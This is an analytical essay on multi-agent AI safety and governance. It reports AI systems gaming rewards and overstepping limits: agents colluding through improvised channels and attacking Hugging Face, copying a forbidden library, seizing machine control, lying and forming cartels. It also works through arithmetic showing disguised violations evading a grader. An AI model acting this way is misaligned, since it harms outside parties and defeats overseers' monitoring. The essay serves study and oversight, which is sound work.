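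The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. But each provider does this for its own product, and the Act does not give any provider the right to inspect or stop another company's agents.

Courts can assign responsibility more easily when they can identify a single deployer. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own statements. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026 over incidents that include the attack on Hugging Face, also concerns agents owned by one company. If those agents had belonged to 300 companies, the state would first have had to work out which company's agent did what.

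*Law at the Speed of AI* calls this difficulty the "legal attribution gap". For each action, the law needs to establish whom the agent acted for, whether that person had the authority and legal capacity, what rights and duties followed, whether anyone can enforce them, and who is liable for harm. The paper proposes a system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture to answer these questions while agents are working:

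1. The owner enters the agent in an independent register, which ties it to an identified legal person.
2. The owner attaches terms that software can read, such as permission to buy servers for up to $10,000.
3. A component called the legal interlock checks each action against the current terms before the agent acts.
4. When two companies trade, each company's interlock applies the same version of their contract and reports its decision.
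5. Other software compares the reports and records any mismatch against both companies.

In the server purchase, the interlock should have applied the lower limit before the agent closed the deal. If the company withdrew the agent's authority altogether, the system would also notify the interlocks of other companies that rely on it.

By default, however, the comparison in the last step happens only after the action. The companies can require both interlocks to approve certain actions in advance, but this would be slower. The comparison also cannot detect harmful patterns in the content of exchanges that the companies encrypt end to end. The paper's claims about preventing failures are design claims that still need formal proofs, and its simulations have not yet produced results.

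The proposal is also less helpful to people outside the contract. Two companies can agree how to share their losses, but their agreement may not cover a stranger whom their agents harm together. The paper calls the relationship between such contracts and ordinary liability law the most significant legal question its design leaves open.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents somewhat like a corporation, which is liable as a single entity even if no single employee caused the harm. This could work for a group with a stable membership and assets to pay claims. Agents that come together for only one transaction have neither, so a law that made the group liable would still need to specify who pays.

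### Binding rules or voluntary arrangements?

The main argument for binding rules is that the people who could prevent harm are not always the ones who suffer it. Sellers benefit when their agents keep prices high, and owners of unsafe agents may never meet their victims. Reid and colleagues describe the same problem for shared resources, where agents that hold back lose out to those that take more. A legal duty would apply to every owner within a country's jurisdiction, including those who would never join a voluntary scheme.

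Strict liability, which makes owners pay for harm even when they are not at fault, would give them a strong reason to be careful. But *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that imposing it before owners can trace and insure against the risk could deter them from using agents at all.

Voluntary arrangements can change faster than laws and do not require every country to agree. MCP, A2A and Let's Encrypt all spread without a law requiring their use. Premature rules might also lock in a poor technical standard or impose costs that only large companies can absorb. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, some banks have begun, on their own initiative, to block other businesses' agents from customer accounts because the banks cannot tell what the customer authorised. This protects the accounts but also shuts out agents that customers did authorise.

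Tomašev and colleagues mention a compromise in which the government sets safety goals and licensed private auditors compete to certify that companies meet them. The government would have to supervise the auditors because owners would otherwise have an incentive to choose the most lenient auditor.

Binding rules seem most justified for agents that can spend money, make contracts or transfer other people's data. Owners of these agents should have to register a responsible party and report serious incidents. Registration would give victims and investigators someone to contact, though it would not make an agent safe. Message formats can remain voluntary, because companies already benefit when their agents can interpret one another's messages.

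### Authority over a group that no one owns

Even if every agent had a registered owner, nobody might be in charge of the group. Suppose thousands of households use agents to find the cheapest electricity supplier. When one supplier cuts its price, all the agents switch to it. The supplier then raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents switch to another supplier. Reid and colleagues describe how this cycle could destabilise a market, even though each agent does what its owner asked.

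A temporary pause might break the cycle, but each household can pause only its own agent. Any household that keeps switching while the others wait still gets the lower price. Getting everyone to agree during the emergency is also unrealistic. If 300 owners are each 99% likely to respond in time, the chance that all of them do is 5%.

Owners would therefore have to authorise someone in advance to order a pause. Stock exchanges already halt trading during sudden price swings, and cybersecurity teams coordinate their response to attacks that affect many companies. Reid and colleagues conclude that the technical components are well understood. But no organisation has brought the operators of agent platforms together to connect these components, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if its order interrupted harmless work elsewhere. A mistaken pause could delay both a hospital's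 supplies and a household's switch to another supplier.

Some agents may have no accountable owner, for example if they keep running after their owner has disappeared or copy themselves onto other computers. In the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a registered agent without an owner would lose its authority when its credential expired, and other registered parties would refuse to deal with it. But if it still had computing power and money, it could continue to deal with parties outside the system.

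Almost any agent needs computing and payment services, so the companies that provide them could cut off a group's access. They would first have to identify the group's accounts, often from evidence held by competitors or by companies in other countries. They would also need a legal basis for closing accounts that had not broken the companies' own rules. No one currently has the authority to decide whether to cut off the whole group.

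## Can agents be trained and tested to coordinate only as permitted?

Owners would rarely need to cut off a group whose members coordinated only when allowed. Developers therefore want agents that cooperate in a team but work alone in an exam. OpenAI trains its leading models for teamwork with an official collaboration tool. In July 2026 the company wanted its agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them set up their own way to communicate.

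### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched millions of past training and test runs for earlier signs of the same conduct. It found rare cases in which agents communicated through improvised channels during training, even with the collaboration tool switched off. Typically, one agent had left a note in a shared service as a memory aid or to test the service, and another agent found the note and inferred that other agents were present. OpenAI gives an invented example in which an agent writes its answer to question 12 into a web address on a shared page and asks for the answer to question 19.

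OpenAI believes this began as generalisation, in which a model applies what it learned in one situation to another. The model had learned that working with other agents through the official tool was useful, so it looked for other agents where it had no tool.

Rewards also strengthened agents' habit of getting around obstacles. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. Another had to set a particular time on a social-media post. Its interface did not allow this, so it took control of its machine and changed the time that way. Both agents were rewarded, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks but says it cannot catch them all at the scale of its training. It also wants agents to find some shortcuts, which makes it hard to define which ones are off limits.

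| What OpenAI measured | What it inferred | What would test the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Agents sometimes improvised channels in training without the collaboration tool | Practice with the tool generalised | Train two copies of a model, one without that practice |
| Agents earned rewards for cheating and for probing their surroundings, and did both more as training went on | The rewards reinforced the habit | Repeat the training with the faulty tasks repaired |
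| Serious unauthorised communication rose sharply in one training run, while the overall rate stayed roughly level | The July message board fits this pattern | Make the same measurement in other runs and models |

The last row matters for anyone who monitors training, because an alarm based on the total rate of unpermitted communication can miss a rise in serious cases. Suppose agents communicate without permission in 1% of runs throughout training, but the share of those cases that are serious grows from one in 100 to one in five. Serious cases would then be 20 times as common.

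OpenAI's causal explanation is plausible but less certain than its measurements. The model was also becoming more capable during training, and it trained while a real message board was open, so it may have learned from other agents' notes rather than from the official tool. Anthropic has somewhat better causal evidence about a different habit because it changed the training and observed the result. William Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how Claude models lied and formed cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left both out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared, although this does not show which was responsible.

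Neither kind of practice explains why some agents in July risked their own scores for the group. A shared reward might. In an early experiment with simple simulated agents, OpenAI gave each agent the sum of everyone's rewards to encourage collaboration. Suppose ten agents each have a 10% chance of earning one point, and one of them can give up its chance to raise each of the others' chances to 20%. On average, an agent that does this loses 0.1 points if it receives only its own reward, but gains 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points if it receives the group's total.

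Alternatively, the model may have learned to carry out other agents' assignments without weighing the benefit. Developers would then fix the problem by changing whose instructions the model accepts rather than how they divide the reward. Outsiders cannot yet tell which explanation is right, partly because, as Wijk and colleagues note, OpenAI redacted some details of the model's training.

The behavior also occurs outside impossible hacking tests. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were doing a web-retrieval task. It also occurs in more than one company's models. According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. Anthropic probably trains its models for teamwork too. If models without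 such training did the same, changing how models are trained to collaborate would not be enough to prevent the behavior.

### Would the safeguards in OpenAI's products have helped?

In preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, OpenAI replaced the lighter prompts it uses to test research models with the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) from one of its products. It found that the product's safeguards could cut a model's tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold. OpenAI identifies the product as ChatGPT in one passage and as Codex, its coding agent, in another.

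OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. This matters because a restriction in the harness might also hold for a stronger model, whereas a prompt works only as long as the model follows it.

We also learn little about a group from a lower rate for each agent. Reducing the July attack 100-fold would have left seven agents instead of 700, but those seven might have been enough to attract the rest.

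OpenAI also tested its automatic review on records of the attack. In this review, a second model examines any action that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested, which is encouraging because blocking an early action could have prevented later ones. However, agents could post on the message board with the ordinary permissions they used to install software, so the review might not have examined those messages. OpenAI does not give a false-alarm rate for this test, and because the test used recordings, it does not show how agents would react to a refusal.

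Both tests concern ExploitGym and a kind of attack that OpenAI already understood, so neither result shows what would happen with new tasks or stronger models. A different task may offer shortcuts that the prompt does not mention, and a stronger model may find a route in which every step looks routine. A fairer test would fix the prompt, harness and reviewing model first, then try them on tasks and models that were not used to design them.

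### Changing the training without hiding the problem

OpenAI plans to change how it trains and tests its models. It will add more material on unauthorised access and harm to third parties to pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it will make more use of models that score an agent's conduct as well as its results, and will reward agents for being honest about their actions and failures. It will also train agents to withstand messages from unverified channels, and set levels of severity at which staff must intervene in a training run. Tests will cover models that customers never use, including those that help train other models.

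Severity levels would capture the pattern that a total can miss. The scoring is riskier because a model can learn to avoid the signs that a grader checks for. Anderson argues that adding another grader will not solve this while the unwanted behaviour still leads to high rewards, because the rewards will then favour subtler forms of it.

Suppose unauthorised help is worth one point to an agent, and a grader deducts two points whenever it detects a request for it. The grader detects 90% of open requests but only 20% of disguised ones. An open request then changes the agent's score by an average of 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 points, and a disguised one by 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6. Working alone adds nothing, so training favours disguised requests. If developers repair the task so that outside help is worth nothing, a disguised request loses an average of 0.4 points. Removing the benefit is therefore safer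 than relying on punishment, but it is not always possible because help from other agents is often useful.

Developers can check whether a model is disguising violations by keeping one detector out of training. If the grader used in training detects 90% fewer violations and the separate detector finds only 20% fewer, the model has probably learned mainly to satisfy the grader. The separate detector has to look for different evidence than the grader does, such as data that reached another agent, or it may miss the same disguised violations.

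A remedy for one coordination problem can also worsen another. OpenAI wants agents that resist manipulation by other agents, but Anthropic partly blamed training for that purpose for the lying and cartels in its simulated businesses. In another Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, agents instructed to convert a shared codebase to different programming languages often sabotaged one another. An agent that holds to its own task is harder to recruit into an unauthorised group but may be more likely to fight for control of a shared file.

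### Why tests of one agent do not predict a group

If an agent can be in any of 20 situations that differ in important ways, 20 tests would cover them. Five such agents can be in 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations of situations, and the order in which they act adds more cases to test.

Agents also respond to one another. Imagine that an agent on its own breaks a rule in 1% of runs, but always breaks it after seeing another agent do so. In a group of 100, the chance that at least one agent starts is

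1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Suppose each of 100 agents has an independent 1% chance of starting a prohibited action, and all the others follow if any agent starts. Each agent would then break the rule 1% of the time when tested alone, but about 63% of the time in the group. Real agents are less predictable, and their peers can also restrain them, so a tester cannot estimate the group's rate by applying a standard correction to the single-agent result.

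Test runs with groups of agents vary a great deal because one chance discovery can change the rest of the run. It is also hard to decide which systems a test should include. OpenAI was testing agents in separate sandboxes, but the result also depended on the package service and, eventually, Hugging Face. Testers may miss the behaviour if they leave out such services, but they may cause real harm if they include the live internet.

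Few developers publish tests of this kind. Anderson found only two examples in the reports that companies issue with new models: Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. Reid and colleagues likewise list multi-agent evaluation as a gap, and the controls they recommend depend on filling it.

### Five simulated societies

The best-known attempt to observe groups for longer is *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), a simulation by the company Emergence AI. It put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Each agent had lasting memory, more than 120 tools and a role such as engineer or mediator. Agents needed resources to stay alive, and could pass laws with 70% of the vote. Written rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception. In four towns all the agents ran on the same model, with a different model in each town, and the fifth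 town mixed all four models.

The table counts assaults, thefts and arson as violations. It counts a deception only where the town's records confirmed that an agent had lied, usually by claiming to have no credits left when asking others for some.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Violations, as a share of actions | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 5 |
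| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all lost within four days | 4.6% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | From 0.04% for Claude agents to 4.2% for Gemini agents | 12 |

The ranking depends on what one counts. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) calls Claude "the safest" in its headline, but the Claude town also had the most confirmed deceptions, even excluding 11 more cases that its agents had declared to be experiments. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of those votes were in favour, which could mean real agreement or a reluctance to object.

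Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it. Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions when grouped only with each other, and in 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents committed no violations in their own group but a few in the mixed town. The researchers call this "normative drift" and argue that a safety certificate for a model on its own may not hold in a mixed group.

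The conclusion is reasonable, but this evidence for it is weak. The Claude result rests on three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent. The Grok comparison is between a town that collapsed within four days and one that lasted 15, so scarcity or the stage of the simulation could explain part of the difference. Agents running the same model also differed widely. In the mixed town, two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 violations, and the third committed three.

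Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the overall pattern was consistent, but their figures come from one representative run of each. Exact numbers varied between runs, which may be why heise online's *Research simulation* reports more than 350 crimes in the mixed town. The researchers also used cheaper models rather than each company's best. They acknowledge these limits and make no statistical claim about which model is better.

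The researchers work for Emergence AI, which, according to Verdict, builds autonomous agents for businesses and software to coordinate them. The company therefore has an interest in persuading customers that agents need a well-designed system around them, and the paper recommends software that checks each action before it takes effect. This interest does not make the findings wrong, and others can check the counts because the researchers published prompts, settings and logs.

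Their audit of deception shows that a test can greatly exaggerate misconduct if it scores conversations without checking what happened. A language model flagged 28 deceptions in the mixed town, but the records confirmed only 12. Seven were false alarms, some of them honest reports of another agent's theft, and nobody could verify the other nine. Agents also talked about misconduct more than they carried it out. The Grok town alone had about 25 offers to buy votes, but the records confirmed only two completed trades across all five towns.

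### Did the rules fail because nothing enforced them?

The towns' software blocked some actions, such as voting away from the town hall. It did not block assaults, thefts or arson, even though the rules prohibited them. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, argues that missing enforcement is the mechanism behind the collapses. Many agents review their own plans and flag dangerous steps, but the harness carries out the plan anyway. If a check detects an attack with probability *p*ᵈ and the harness then stops with probability *p*ᵉ, it prevents the attack with probability

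*p*ᵈ × *p*ᵉ

When *p*ᵉ is zero, better detection does not help. Wang tested this by inserting harmful steps into agents' plans. These attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time when the harness only recorded the flags, and 10.8% of the time when a flag stopped the run. For the five commercial models in the main test, at most 2% of attacks succeeded and at most 2% of harmless tasks were stopped by mistake.

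This is good evidence for making a warning trigger a stop. The theory behind it is less accurate, because it predicts that nearly all attacks would succeed without enforcement, and more than half failed. It apparently doesn't account for attacks that fail for other reasons. Some flags were also too vague for the harness to interpret, which is why 31.7% of attacks on Grok 4.3 still succeeded in a larger set of tasks.

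The experiments test single agents under attack, not the simulated towns, which Wang uses as an analogy. Missing enforcement explains how agents could commit arson, but all five towns lacked enforcement, so it cannot explain why Gemini's agents committed many arsons and Claude's committed none. Enforcement also would not have saved the GPT-5-mini town, where agents broke few rules and died because they did not secure enough resources. Running the same towns with the forbidden actions blocked would test Wang's explanation directly.

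### A better experiment

Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports AISI's finding that many tests of whether models secretly pursue their own aims relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. A test of group coordination could avoid these faults by changing a few conditions and keeping the rest constant.

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Group size | 10 or 100 agents |
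| Communication | No known channel, an approved tool, or a shared service that agents may use only for files |
| Task | Solvable or impossible |
| Models | Model A, model B, or half of each |

That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 conditions. With ten runs of each, the experiment needs 360 runs and 19,800 agents, a similar scale to OpenAI's tests in July. Agents should work in a sealed copy of the services they would normally use, and testers should replace that copy after each run so that no notes carry over to the next. Single agents should do the same tasks for comparison.

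Before starting, the researchers would publish what they expect and what they will count:

- the share of runs in which agents exchange task information through a channel they may not use
- the share in which any agent affects a system outside its task
- the number of agents that join after the first violation
- the share of permitted work that the group completes

In the runs with an approved tool, some tasks should require cooperation, because agents should still coordinate when permitted while learning to refrain otherwise. People who judge unclear cases should not know which condition a run belongs to.

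Ten runs are too few to judge one condition alone, because ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%. But each combination of group size and communication would have 60 runs, which gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the violation rate from 10% to 30%. Detecting rarer problems would take many more runs.

A developer could also use the experiment to test OpenAI's explanation by making models A and B two versions of one model, identical except that only A had practised with the collaboration tool. If both improvised channels equally often, the practice would probably not be the main cause. Only a company that can train such models could run this test, and it would have to repeat it for later models.

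### Too few incidents to learn from

Experiments only test conditions their designers think of, so researchers also need records of what goes wrong in practice. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in a May 2026 report, including some in which agents left their sandboxes or faked results. METR (2026) scores incidents by how far the agent exceeded its instructions and how much it did to avoid detection, but neither scale measures coordination. Researchers also can't calculate an incident rate from a list of incidents unless companies disclose how many runs they searched.

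Anthropic did disclose this for one search. TechFeed reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude had reached real organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. A faulty setting had left the test environment connected to the internet. At that rate, showing that a new training method halves the rate of such incidents would take more than a million runs each with the old and new methods.

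Companies could collect more data by reporting harmless precursors to break-ins, such as notes that agents leave for one another, because these are more common than break-ins. But reporting only their total can be misleading. In OpenAI's training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication did not show that serious cases were increasing.

Independent investigators could learn more from the few serious cases. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that they be allowed to run the models involved, interview staff, read complete records and search the training data for similar conduct. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

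The August investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover training. OpenAI has kept copies of the research model in restricted storage, so a later investigation could still rerun the July tests on it without a message board and measure how often it looks for other agents. Comparing it with copies saved earlier in training could show when this behavior appeared. Such work would need strict containment, and OpenAI would have to agree to it or a regulator would have to require it.
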